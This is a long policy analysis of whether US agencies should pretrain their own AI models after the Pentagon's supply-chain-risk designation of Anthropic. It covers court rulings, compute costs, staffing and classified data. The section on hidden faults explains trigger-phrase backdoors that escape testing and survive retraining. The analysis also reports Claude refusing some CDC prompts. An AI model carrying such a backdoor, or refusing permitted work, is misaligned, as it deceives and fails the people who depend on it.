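Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had designated it under two laws. Judge Lin in California heard the case on one of these laws, which covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it. On 27 August she ruled that this describes covert attacks, not a company that openly insists on contract terms. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand.

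Her findings on who controls a deployed model matter most for the question of building in-house. Once Claude Gov is running on the government's systems, Anthropic cannot read the users' prompts, change the model or shut it down. It also can't patch the model like ordinary software, so to change Claude's behaviour it has to train a replacement, which the department and its cloud providers test before approving. The government offered no evidence to the contrary. It conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model and argued instead that it could not trust Anthropic.

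The other designation, made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, went to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. On 8 April the judges refused to suspend it while they considered the case. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing the military's AI supply during a war, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*. On 25 September they upheld the designation by two votes to one, with the majority finding "ample support" for it, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*.

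The majority's reasoning depended on the verb "manipulate", according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The Act covers the risk that someone may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it, and the majority held that a supplier can manipulate a product without malice. The government had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with Claude Gov after deployment. The majority found it sufficient that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates. It also cited tasks that Claude had refused, although Anthropic had since resolved those problems.

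Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that she argued Anthropic met the law's definition of a supply-chain risk, but a "not" is probably missing, since the argument as reported would give her no reason to dissent.

The two rulings contradict each other on motive, though both can be right about the law because the two statutes are worded differently. Judge Lin found that the government acted because of Anthropic's speech, while the D.C. Circuit found no causal connection and attributed the action to the failed negotiations. Lin had the better evidence, since the memo lists the company's conduct in the press among the factors that raised the risk. The appeals judges gave more weight to the war with Iran, which began within days of the break, and to the Pentagon's authority over its own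 security.

In practice the Pentagon has kept its ban. After the first rulings in April, MeriTalk reported that Anthropic could not win Defense Department contracts and contractors could not use Claude in their work for the department, but other agencies and other work were unaffected. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

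Courts usually deny petitions for rehearing. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) nevertheless thinks a rehearing is likely, because the D.C. Circuit has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The petition was apparently still pending in early December 2026.

Anthropic has survived the ban, which it told Judge Lin could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. On 19 November it raised $81.3 billion in a stock-market listing, about 400 times the maximum value of its Pentagon agreement. The department evidently can't rely on its spending to persuade such a company. On 20 November Michael said on television that Anthropic was still "definitely" a supply-chain risk.

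### Who cut off whom

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. The known losses of access give that charge little support.

| When | What was lost | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) found that Claude refused some of its prompts | Anthropic, through the refusals in its ordinary commercial version; it then worked with the agency to fix them |
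| From 27 February 2026 | The Treasury, Veterans Affairs and other civilian agencies lost Anthropic's models | The president |
| From March 2026 | The Pentagon began removing Claude from its systems, with a limit of 180 days | Hegseth, after the president's order |
| From March 2026 | Military contractors had to keep Claude out of their Pentagon work | Hegseth |
| June 2026 | Parts of the NSA lost Mythos 5 | The White House |

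The only loss that began with Anthropic affected a public-health agency that was using the wrong edition of the product. In every other case somebody in the government gave the order, and Anthropic had offered to keep things running during a handover. (The civilian agencies' ban lasted about a month before Judge Lin suspended it.)

The Pentagon could answer that a commander who may not use Claude for a task has lost a capability, even if the software still works. This is a fair point about the two forbidden uses, but the department said it wanted neither. It chose to give up most of what it lost in 2026, in defence of the principle that no supplier should set such terms.

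### Does an agency need its own model to escape a veto?

*The National Security Case for Public AI*, a position paper from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, makes a broad case for government ownership. The paper uses "public AI" to mean state-owned computing, data and models, together with regulation of private AI companies like that of public utilities. Glenn Lockwood, who has worked in government supercomputing, published a hostile passage-by-passage commentary on the paper.

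The Vanderbilt paper's argument starts from the risk that a contractor might withhold critical products over a political difference. It cites Elon Musk's control of the Starlink satellite network during the war in Ukraine. Lockwood asked when a major technology firm had ever done that to the US government. He thought it would be foolish, since companies outlast presidencies and government customers would remember. Anthropic is now the obvious candidate, but it is a poor example because it withheld permission for two uses and kept supplying the product.

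Agencies can protect themselves against a real withdrawal in several ways that are cheaper than training a model. One is to buy from several companies, as Michael himself proposes. Green (2026), an Army acquisition officer, recommends "gateway" services in *The Make-or-Buy Line has Moved*, an essay in War on the Rocks. These services offer many companies' models through a single connection and let users switch whenever another model becomes better. A gateway makes the agency dependent on its operator, but an operator is easier to replace than a frontier laboratory.

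A single laboratory refusing looks more likely than several suppliers insisting on the same limits. Staff at OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, so some people inside the companies that replaced it sympathise with its views. Those companies' managers still signed contracts.

Contract clauses against shutting off a model, which NSPM-11 now encourages, would have changed little for Claude Gov, because Anthropic had no access to it. They matter more for models that run on a company's own servers. They also do not address the issue that caused the break, which was how the customer may use a working model. The "any lawful use" clause settles that issue if the company agrees to it.

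Hosting the weights prevents the company from shutting off the model, as Judge Lin's findings show, but the company still controls the next version. An open-weight model makes an agency less dependent on the developer, who cannot take the model back once the agency has downloaded it. Green suggests that the Pentagon make more use of models such as Google's Gemma. But the best open models have generally trailed the best closed ones, so an agency that relies only on open models accepts a somewhat weaker tool.

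To escape a veto, an agency therefore needs to pretrain its own model only if it insists on having the best available model without anyone's consent. Green thinks that goal is out of reach because the military services lack the time and resources to match the companies. The leading model developers raised three times as much in the first quarter of 2026 as the Pentagon requested for AI and its related command networks for a whole year. Lockwood calls it "not tractable, full stop" for the government to compete head-on with the largest AI companies.

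Green also argues that the Pentagon's worst dependence is on its command systems rather than on AI models. He notes that it requested about $2.3 billion for a single year of licences and services for the Maven Smart System and one other command system. Moving the data and rebuilding all the connections between systems would cost so much that the Pentagon can hardly leave. If Green is right, training its own model and running it inside Maven would end the Pentagon's dependence on outside models, but not its dependence on Maven, which is harder to end.

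### Keeping secrets and finding hidden faults

The second premise is that secrets are safer with a model the government built. Part of the concern is that a company might see what intelligence analysts type into its model. An agency can address that through how the model is hosted, without training its own. Claude Gov recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic could not see the scores.

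Hidden faults are much harder to deal with. A developer could train a model to behave normally until a particular phrase appears in its input, and then to give wrong answers. A tester who never types the phrase will probably never find the fault. Michael raised this danger in his memo, where he called Claude a black box that might contain "hidden biases or backdoors". Judge Lin replied that the government had not explained why its own tests would miss them, and had reported no sign of tampering from an audit of the Anthropic software it already had. Her point counts against the designation, but a clean audit is only weak evidence that a model has no deliberately hidden faults.

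The D.C. Circuit's reasoning, if applied consistently, supports agencies pretraining their own models. If a supplier is a risk because it trained the model and could influence the next version, then OpenAI, Google and SpaceX are risks too. Retraining an open-weight model would not remove the risk, because a hidden behaviour can survive further training. Only an agency that pretrained its own model could rule out tampering by a supplier. It would still have to trust its own engineers and contractors, and the internet text it trained on, where an enemy could plant material.

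Only this premise requires Level 4, and the Pentagon doesn't seem to believe it. It replaced Claude with models from other companies, which have the same power over training as Anthropic. Its position is closer to the one its lawyers ended up with, that it trusts some suppliers but not Anthropic.

### Fitting the mission and serving the public

Supporters of in-house development also expect it to produce models better suited to government work. Michael complained in November that Anthropic's terms prohibit battlefield management and weapons development, which would rule out much of what the Pentagon and its contractors do. That is hard to reconcile with the court record, in which Anthropic had offered to drop all but two of its restrictions. He may have been describing the older terms, or reading the ban on autonomous warfare broadly. In either case, a different contract or supplier would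 solve the problem without the government having to train its own model.

Refusals that come from the model itself take only a little more work to fix. The CDC's trouble ended after Anthropic and its partners adjusted the service. An agency that holds open weights can make such changes itself, at Level 3. Pretraining helps mainly where the data are unlike anything a commercial model was trained on, such as raw radar signals, and a model for those could be small and specialised.

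Much of what people call fit comes from the software around the model. Green used commercial models to build a searchable database of about 60,000 pages of acquisition law and regulations in two weekends, for about $1,700 in model fees. Using a standard government costing method, he estimates that a four-person team would have needed a year and roughly a million dollars. The comparison favors his approach, because he built a prototype and compared it with an estimate rather than a real bid. Even if he is off by a factor of ten, an agency could build its own tools on rented models and own everything except the model.

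The Vanderbilt paper also objects more broadly that companies follow profit. It says technology firms have spent billions of dollars on deciding which videos and advertisements people see, and far less on veterans' benefits. Lockwood answers that these are applications, and that most of the cost of a public AI system would go into duplicating the infrastructure and models beneath them, which would not by itself help veterans. His answer fits Green's experience. A government that wants AI for neglected public purposes can pay for applications without pretraining its own models.

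The dispute also fits badly with a contrast between greedy companies and a public-spirited state. Anthropic risked billions in revenue over limits it said protected the public, although a reputation for principle has commercial value too. The paper claims that public AI would be free from "the whims of powerful private citizens". Lockwood calls this absurd, given how American political campaigns raise money.

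The paper's case is stronger on dangerous capabilities. It argues that if a future model has them, government employees who answer to the public should be the first to encounter it, rather than corporate engineers. That would require the government to pretrain frontier models itself or take over a developer that does. Testing a company's model before release would give officials early access at much lower cost, but the company's engineers would still encounter it first.

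### Learning to judge what one buys

The last premise is that an agency that builds models will be better at buying them. The Vanderbilt paper argues that outsourcing reduces the government's knowledge, and that in-house experts could assess suppliers' claims and get fairer prices. Lockwood doubts that the government can hire such experts. He thinks the "more affordable mission-driven staff" the paper describes don't exist in AI, because the companies pay so much more.

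Michael's memo is the best evidence for the paper's side. He wrote that Claude could "degrade as new data is introduced" by Anthropic and that the company might disable it during operations. Neither was true of a model that does not change once it is installed, and the government later backed away from the claim that Anthropic had access to the installed model. Perhaps the Pentagon's leaders did not understand what they had bought. Judge Lin's explanation was that they wanted to make an example of Anthropic, which more expertise would not have prevented. Both explanations could be true, since a department with strong technical staff would have found it harder to put such claims in writing.

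Gaining this expertise doesn't require building a frontier model. People learn how training shapes behaviour by retraining open-weight models and by pretraining small ones, and the Pentagon already runs its own tests on each new Claude model before approving it. Lockwood points to the Energy Department's supercomputing programmes, which have kept their expertise for decades while contractors built most of the machines. The hope of better prices is weaker. A supplier will lower its price only if it believes the government could build something comparable, and it would have little reason to believe that about a frontier model.

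### Supplier limits as a safeguard

Anthropic's two limits also matter for safety, whoever owns the model. The limit on autonomous warfare was partly a warning from the developer about Claude's reliability. If Amodei was right, a contract permitting that use would not make Claude more reliable. An agency that trained its own model would have to find such weaknesses itself, and someone inside it would need the standing to tell a general that the model wasn't ready.

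The limits were a weak check on unlawful use. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts, so it relied on the customer's promise and on whatever its staff happened to hear. The only public example of that informal channel is the executive who questioned the use of Claude during an operation, and Michael then cited the question as a reason to call the company a security risk. Trade associations told the US District Court for the Northern District of California that their members feared similar treatment, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a logistics firm that won't send staff into a war zone without protection could face the same.

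Supporters of the Pentagon see the limits as private power over an elected government. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business. He objects when a supplier the military relies on reserves control over lawful uses, because commanders then can't be certain which capabilities they have. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company". This position has a good democratic argument behind it, since voters can remove a president but not Amodei, and people who like his limits might dislike those of the next chief executive.

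A supplier's power depends on whether the customer can leave. Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals court that the government could choose not to buy Claude if it did not meet the government's needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Judge Lin agreed that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers. While several companies offer comparable models, one company's limits bind the government only as long as it wants that company's product. If one company were far ahead, its terms would be nearly as binding as law, and the Pentagon's complaint would be much stronger.

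Building in-house would end the company's power, but it would also remove the check the company provides. The Vanderbilt paper concedes that the US government has spied on civil-rights leaders and collected data in bulk, and it asks for strict privacy rules and independent oversight of any public AI. Lockwood questions why only public AI should have such rules. One answer is that an outside company can at least refuse to sign, as Anthropic did, while an agency's own laboratory would have to refuse its employer.

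## Money, computing power, staff and data

To train a frontier model, an agency would need money, computing power, skilled staff and data, all of which the leading companies already have. The US government could find the money and could probably get the computing power within a few years. Finding the staff would be much harder, and the secret data that only agencies hold would help less than one might expect.

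### Money

US intelligence has two budgets. The National Intelligence Program pays for all of the CIA and the strategic work of agencies such as the NSA, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, while the Military Intelligence Program pays for activities that meet needs specific to the Defense Department. For fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, the administration requested $81.9 billion for the National Intelligence Program (ODNI, *DNI Releases FY 2027 Budget Request Figure for the National Intelligence Program*, 2026) and $50.0 billion for the Military Intelligence Program (Department of War, *Fiscal Year 2027 Military Intelligence Program Budget Request*).

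Almost everything below those totals is secret, so outsiders can't tell how much would go to AI. ExecutiveGov's *DOW Discloses $31B FY26 Military Intelligence Program Budget* reports that Congress appropriated $30.9 billion for the military programme in 2026, so the Pentagon is requesting about 62 per cent more. The extra $19 billion could pay for a large AI training programme, though it could just as easily pay for satellites. The national programme has less room for a large new project, because its request is only about 5 per cent above the $78.1 billion reported in ExecutiveGov's *ODNI Discloses $78.1B in FY2026 Intelligence Appropriations*.

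The Pentagon has been more open about its own AI plans. Its 2027 request includes $58.5 billion for AI and joint command systems, and MeriTalk reports that $46 billion of this is for a multi-year "sovereign AI arsenal". DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* describes a $29.5 billion "AI Arsenal" plan for 2027, under which the department would build hardened, high-security data centres at several sites and fill them with AI chips. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure* reports a $4.2 billion line for "Sovereign Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure". These figures probably overlap, so adding them would count some of the money twice.

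"Sovereign" here refers to the computers. A Pentagon official told DefenseScoop that the initiative was an investment in "government-owned AI infrastructure", and the request comes as the department hurries to put commercial models into its operations. The government would own the computers but could keep running other developers' models on them. An agency that wanted to pretrain a model would still need this kind of site.

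Much of this money may never arrive. The White House's *Fiscal Year 2027 Topline Fact Sheet* (2026) splits the defence request into $1.1 trillion of ordinary spending and $350 billion that depends on reconciliation, a procedure that lets a simple majority in the Senate pass a budget bill. All of the $4.2 billion line and at least part of the AI Arsenal depend on reconciliation. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and analysts expect the reconciliation bill to have no chance of passing once the new members sit in January, according to Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk*. A stopgap bill funds the government until 11 December. Such bills usually stop agencies from starting new programmes, and the $4.2 billion line is new, with no funding in 2025 or 2026.

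Military commands tend to spend their existing AI money on products. Cyber Command, which runs the military's hacking operations, got its first dedicated AI funding in 2026 and is spending it on trials of commercial models and on infrastructure that lets operators swap one model for another, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026). Lackey (2026) points out in *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* that most command software has to be funded from the same operating budget as training and maintenance, which the Iran war has drained. Lackey, who works for a company that sells such software, complains that the White House's $87.6 billion emergency request in June included no dedicated money for it. AI-focused defence firms spent more than $10 million on lobbying in the first nine months of 2026, according to Defense Daily's *AI-Focused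 Defense Firms Increase Lobbying Expenditures by More Than 60 Percent*. A state laboratory would have to compete with these firms for funds.

The companies have much more to spend than the agencies. By Green's count, the top AI model developers raised $178 billion in venture funding in the first quarter of 2026, which is more than both intelligence budgets for a year. Anthropic's stock-market listing raised almost exactly the amount of the National Intelligence Program's budget request for 2027. The cloud companies that supply the developers are also investing record amounts.

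These comparisons make the government look weaker than it is, because the companies spend much of their money on serving hundreds of millions of customers. A state laboratory with a few million users would spend far less on this, so the relevant figure is the cost of training.

### What one training run takes

Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in 2025 that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4. A chip of the kind that companies used for such models sustains about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in practice. That is roughly 40 per cent of its rated speed, because chips that work together spend much of their time waiting for data from one another. The rest is division:

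- 5 × 10²⁶ ÷ 4 × 10¹⁴ = 1.25 × 10¹² chip-seconds
- 100 days is 8.64 × 10⁶ seconds, so a 100-day run needs about 145,000 chips
- 1.25 × 10¹² chip-seconds is about 347 million chip-hours, which at $2 an hour costs about $700 million

That is less than 1 per cent of the National Intelligence Program's annual request, so an agency could afford the run itself.

The rental price is misleading because nobody rents out 145,000 chips inside a classified site, so an agency would probably have to buy them. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips sustain perhaps 9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, so about 64,000 of them could do the same work in 100 days. If each chip cost $50,000, including its share of servers, cabling, cooling and building, the total would be about $3.2 billion. The agency could then use the machines for several years.

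The Energy Department already has large computers. El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, has about 44,500 AMD chips and simulates nuclear weapons. The department also plans a machine called Solstice, with 100,000 Blackwell chips, at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. The table shows how long each would take to train a model using as much computing as Grok 4, and one using five times as much.

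| Machine | Assumed speed per chip (operations per second) | Days for 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Days for five times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 145,000 chips, as above | 4 × 10¹⁴ | 100 | 500 |
| El Capitan | 4 × 10¹⁴ | about 325 | about 1,620 |
| Solstice, cautious estimate | 4 × 10¹⁴ | about 145 | about 720 |
| Solstice, at a likely Blackwell speed | 9 × 10¹⁴ | about 64 | about 320 |

The estimate for El Capitan is optimistic, since it assumes that software written for Nvidia's chips would run equally well on AMD's. El Capitan's published speed of about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, at which the run would take almost nine years, understates how fast it could train a model. That speed is for the very precise arithmetic that physics simulations need. Training uses less precise arithmetic, which the same chips can do about ten times as fast.

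The government owns one machine that could train a model like Grok 4 in about a year, if the weapons designers stopped using it for that long. Solstice could train one in two to five months. On either machine, the resulting model would match one from the summer of 2025.

Newer models probably take more computing power, since developers keep buying larger clusters and now do much more post-training. Developers have also found ways to get the same ability from less computing power, which helps anyone content to match last year's model. But companies at the frontier have generally used these savings to make the next model better rather than cheaper.

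The final run is also a small part of the cost. Researchers first train many smaller models to choose the design, the mix of data and the speed at which the weights change, because a wrong choice can waste the whole run. Some large runs fail anyway. Post-training, safety testing and running the finished model for users also require computing power. If the final run took a fifth to a tenth of all this research computing, a laboratory that trained one such model a year would use $3.5 billion to $7 billion worth of computing at the same rental price, before paying staff. That is roughly 3 to 5 per cent of the two intelligence budgets combined. Congress could afford it, but it would be one of the larger intelligence programmes, and the laboratory would have to repeat the work the next year to keep up.

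The agencies lack enough chips even to run models built by others. In May 2026 the CIA, the NSA and others could not test or use the newest versions of ChatGPT on classified networks, because those versions need Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which the networks lacked. The White House approved a secret request for $9 billion to fix this, subject to congressional approval, and moved $800 million from other uses to start sooner, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026), first published in The New York Times.

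At the assumed price of $50,000 a chip, $9 billion would pay for about 180,000 chips, more than enough for the worked example. The agencies would still need a training site. They run their classified models mainly on Amazon's cloud, and Amazon and its competitors would have to build physically separate data centres with much more electricity and liquid cooling. Officials expected a significant delay even if the money came at once. If the new chips were spread over several sites to serve analysts, they would be too far apart to train one large model efficiently.

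In March 2026 the Army picked companies to build commercial data centres on its land at Fort Bliss and Dugway Proving Ground, according to DefenseScoop. Drones hit three Amazon data centres the same month, which may explain why the Pentagon wants hardened buildings. A company still owns the machines in its data centre on an Army base, though they are better protected there than in a business park.

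### The Genesis Mission's computers

The Genesis Mission is the closest thing the United States has to a public programme for large-scale government AI. President Trump launched it in November 2025 under the Energy Department, and his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, leads it. It aims to build a central AI platform that combines the national laboratories' supercomputers with their data to speed up scientific research. One early project is a digital copy of a fusion experiment at Princeton. None of the programme's stated aims requires a general-purpose model that could compete with ChatGPT or Claude.

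NSPM-11 also gave Genesis a role in national-security work. The laboratories have some experience in this area. Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* notes that they were the first places to host frontier models in classified settings.

Control of the machines is complicated, partly because contractors operate the laboratories. A company linked to the University of Chicago runs Argonne, for example, and a consortium of universities and engineering firms runs Livermore. Private firms also have a stake in the new computers. Argonne is working with Nvidia and Oracle on two AI supercomputers, including Solstice. Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee expected an AI cluster called Lux in 2026 and expects a larger machine, Discovery, in 2028. In partnerships like these, the companies may supply equipment and capital in return for a share of the computing time. An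 agency that wanted all of Solstice for five months might therefore need Oracle's agreement as well as the Energy Department's. It would also depend on companies for hardware as well as for other resources.

It would also be hard to find a suitable site. Horizon names Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia as the weapons laboratories with classified facilities, and Livermore, Oak Ridge and Argonne as the laboratories whose supercomputers matter most for AI. Only Livermore is in both groups, and its large supercomputer is already committed to other work. Argonne mostly does open science and has many foreign visitors, so an agency could pretrain a model there on public data but would have to rebuild much of the site before using classified data.

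Scientists have criticised how the Genesis money was raised and spent. The administration had already made deep cuts to research, and critics say Genesis took money from existing work and pushed researchers into fields the president favours. Applicants had six weeks to write proposals, with little guidance, and the proposals did not go through peer review. This was a poor start for a frontier laboratory, which needs a team that expects its funding to last for years.

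### Staff

A frontier laboratory needs few people by government standards. If it employed 1,000 researchers and engineers at an average cost of $1 million a year, the total of $1 billion would be about an eightieth of the National Intelligence Program's budget. But the government can rarely pay anyone $1 million a year.

The ordinary federal pay scale ends a little below $200,000 a year, while the most sought-after researchers at AI companies can earn many times that, mostly in shares. Congress has let the intelligence agencies and some Pentagon research offices hire faster and pay somewhat more under their own personnel systems, and NSPM-11 directs agencies to use such powers. But few politicians would defend paying an engineer several times the president's $400,000 salary.

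Contractor-run laboratories such as Livermore and Los Alamos have more freedom over pay than the CIA, because their staff work for the university or company that operates the laboratory. They are therefore more likely to employ a team that builds frontier models. The Energy Department still limits how much of a contractor's payroll it will reimburse, so the laboratories can narrow the pay gap with AI companies but not close it.

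Some people would accept lower pay. A researcher who has just made a fortune from Anthropic's listing might not care about salary, and many engineers would find the work interesting. But ethics law generally bars federal officials from working on matters that affect their own investments, so someone who joined a state laboratory from Anthropic or OpenAI might have to sell her shares in competing companies or get a waiver.

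The need for a security clearance rules out other candidates. Investigators look into an applicant's finances, foreign relatives and past drug use, which can take most of a year for a top-secret clearance. Applicants must normally be US citizens, but many of the best researchers at American AI companies come from China, India and Europe, and a company can put them to work in weeks. A state laboratory could let uncleared staff work on public data and keep the secret stages for a smaller team, much as the Pentagon plans to do with the companies' engineers. The two groups would then struggle to discuss faults that appear only in the secret version of the model.

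The government has been losing technical staff. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which defends civilian government networks, lost about a third of its people in a year, according to Horizon, and some AI specialists left the White House's cyber office within weeks of the June directives. Neither office would train a model, but the departures could discourage people from joining a state laboratory. Horizon, which also recruits people for government posts, describes an urgent shortage of staff who understand AI. To rebuild expertise, the government's personnel office runs Tech Force, which places technologists in agencies for fixed periods. Pretraining depends on people who remember why earlier runs failed, so temporary staff are as poorly suited to it as the planned reserve of outside experts.

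### Could AI replace the missing researchers?

Some people argued in 2026 that this shortage will soon stop mattering because AI systems will do the research themselves. If a model can design experiments, write the code and interpret the results, they said, an agency with enough chips won't need the few thousand people who now build frontier models.

Green's experience gives the argument some support. He built a legal database in two weekends with AI agents, and he thinks Army software teams could match industry if they had the same tools. But he was assembling software from known parts, and he says such teams still need people to review the work at each stage. In research, someone has to decide which of a hundred ideas should get a month on 10,000 chips. There are fewer examples to learn that from, and a bad choice can take weeks to show up.

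AI companies still compete fiercely to hire researchers, even though they have the best models, including unreleased ones, and would save enormous sums by doing without those staff. This suggests that models can't yet replace researchers. That could change quickly, as models already do a growing share of the work, but a company will probably be able to run a laboratory with few people before an agency can.

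An automated researcher would be a frontier model, so the agency would have to get it from a company, whose terms might forbid using it to build a competitor. The best open-weight model would avoid that restriction but would probably be a weaker researcher. The company would also have the tool earlier and have more chips for experiments. Automation might therefore help an agency build a good model with few staff, but not help it catch up.

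The economist Tyler Cowen doubts that governments can build frontier models. He argues that nationalising AI would give the lead to America's competitors, because private companies built the strongest models and governments have a poor record of scaling up advanced software, according to TBPN Digest's *How to lose the AI arms race* (2026). AI that can write code weakens his argument if that record comes from a lack of programmers, but makes little difference if it comes from procurement rules, security approvals and changes of leadership. Green says that government developers can wait 6 to 18 months for security authorisation before they deliver anything. Having an AI agent write an experiment in ten minutes would not shorten that wait.

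Cowen's objection is strongest for the civil service and weaker for the national laboratories, which have written some of the world's most demanding simulation software. But the laboratories developed that software over decades for a few expert users, while the AI companies replace their models every few months.

A laboratory with few human researchers would also be riskier. Its automated researchers could introduce mistakes or hidden behaviour into the next model, and fewer people would understand the work well enough to notice. An agency that automated its research because it could not hire experts would be short of people who could check the results.

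### What agencies know that companies don't

Intelligence agencies hold data that no company can buy: intercepted calls and messages, reports from spies, detailed satellite images, recordings of foreign radars, and records of their own hacking operations. They also have decades of written assessments, many of which are now known to have been right or wrong. A developer could use these assessments and their outcomes to train a model to judge evidence better, which is hard to do with ordinary internet text.

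This data is valuable for particular tasks. AI has been especially useful for finding intercepts that analysts overlooked, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Brigadier General Reid Novotny, Cyber Command's chief AI officer, told Axios that if his command trained a model to hack an entire country, it would know about the hospitals and schools in advance. He was talking about the laws of war, but a model would need detailed records of a country's networks to distinguish a hospital from a military target.

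Secret data can't replace public data, though. The half a million reports in the earlier example amount to one fifteen-thousandth of the text in the pretraining example. Intercepts are far more numerous, but many are poor recordings of fragments of small talk. An agency would have to pretrain on public text and code, and the companies have spent years cleaning and buying such material. They also have hundreds of millions of users whose questions and complaints show where a model fails. The Pentagon could study how its 1.7 million users work with GenAI.mil, but companies' terms commonly forbid customers from training competing models on their models' answers.

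Federal agencies have an advantage over private companies on copyright. The New York Times and other publishers have sued AI companies for training on their work, and a court could in principle order a company to stop. Under a 1960 law, a copyright owner whose work the federal government copies can generally sue it only for money, so an agency might have to pay for its training data, but a publisher could not halt the project.

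Privacy law is a bigger obstacle. Foreign intercepts inevitably include messages to and from Americans. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act and the rules the attorney general approves for each agency limit how staff may keep, search and share those messages. A 2014 law generally requires agencies to delete private communications collected without consent within five years, with broad exceptions for foreign intelligence and for communications between foreigners. Congress wrote these rules for databases, where an administrator can delete a message or record who looked it up. Deleting a message does not remove what a model has already learned from it, and the only reliable way to remove that from the weights is to retrain the model without the message. The older rules also hardly address whether asking such a model a question counts as a search of Americans' data.

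Agencies may be willing to accept limits on the data their models can use. In May 2026 Anthropic and the government were finishing a classified contract for the NSA that would keep Anthropic's model away from Americans' data, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. The contract left out the "any lawful use" clause that the Pentagon had insisted on, and the White House wanted it to be a template for other companies. The agencies could agree fairly easily, since the law already restricts how they collect information on Americans. An agency that trained its own model would have no such contract, so its lawyers would have to set the equivalent limits.

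The agency that produced a classified report can often forbid others to pass it on without permission, and allied services share intelligence on similar terms. A state laboratory that wanted to train a model on reports from several agencies and allies might need consent from each of them. Data on nuclear weapons comes under a separate law, with its own clearances.

The finished model would also be classified. Under the executive order on classified information, anyone who restates classified material in a new form must protect it at the original level. Weights trained on classified reports fit that description well, since users may be able to extract the secrets. Nobody can read through the weights and remove the sensitive parts, so cautious officials would classify the whole model at the level of its most highly classified training data.

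A foreign spy who copied a model trained on classified intelligence could question it about American sources and methods for as long as they liked. The laboratory could not send the model to most outside researchers for safety testing. If even one report later turned out not to belong in the training data, the owners might have to withdraw the whole model.

An agency can keep secrets off the large training cluster by splitting training into two stages. It would pretrain on public data in an ordinary data centre, then copy the weights onto a classified network and train further on secret data there, with no way to move the secret version back. The large cluster would still need protection against theft and tampering. The secret stage could run on a few hundred chips. But an agency that works this way could start equally well from a company's model or an open one, so its unique data is mostly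 a reason to train an existing model further, which is much cheaper than pretraining a new one.

### Which levels the government could afford

Agencies have all they need to use a company's service (Level 1), except steady budgets for subscriptions. They can also host commercial models (Level 2), since millions of staff already have access to such models. The newest models need chips that the classified networks lacked in May, and the $9 billion would help agencies get them if Congress approves it.

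Further training (Level 3) needs so little computing power that any large agency could do it now. Enough engineers know how to do it, and a small team can start the work. The main constraint is getting permission to use the data, followed by the effort of repeating the work whenever a better base model appears.

Whether an agency could pretrain a model (Level 4) depends on the model's size. A national laboratory could train a small or medium-sized model with the computers and staff it has. Matching a leading model from mid-2025 would take most of a year on El Capitan, or a few months on Solstice once it is running, and would need a team that the government hasn't assembled. No agency appears to have the resources to match the best models of late 2026. Congress could provide the money in one budget, but the chips and buildings would take perhaps another two or three years, and hiring the people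 might take longer.

In a takeover (Level 5), the resources already exist but belong to someone else. Buying a leading developer at its market price would be very expensive. Anthropic's listing raised as much as the annual budget requested for the National Intelligence Program, and a listing normally sells only a small part of a company. Seizing a developer would also cost money, because the Constitution requires fair compensation. The government would gain physical assets in return. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, by the blogger jhallard, compares the laboratories to heavy industry, with their land, power supplies and gas turbines, and governments have long experience of directing that sort of capital. The researchers, however, could resign on the day of the takeover.

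Cowen opposes nationalisation, but in March 2026 he predicted on his blog, Marginal Revolution, that if federal officials feel they have no control over AI, the government "will lunge and take over the whole thing". A takeover could probably get the government the buildings, the chips and the current weights, but whether it got a better model the following year would depend on how many of the staff stayed.

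## What earlier secret programmes show

People who think the United States could bring money, industrial plant and scarce scientists together around AI within a few years usually point to the atomic bomb, for which it did so once before. The history of cryptography is a closer match in one way, because outside researchers caught up with the agencies. Surveillance and hacking programmes are better evidence of what agencies do with a secret capability and how long the public takes to find out.

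### The Manhattan Project

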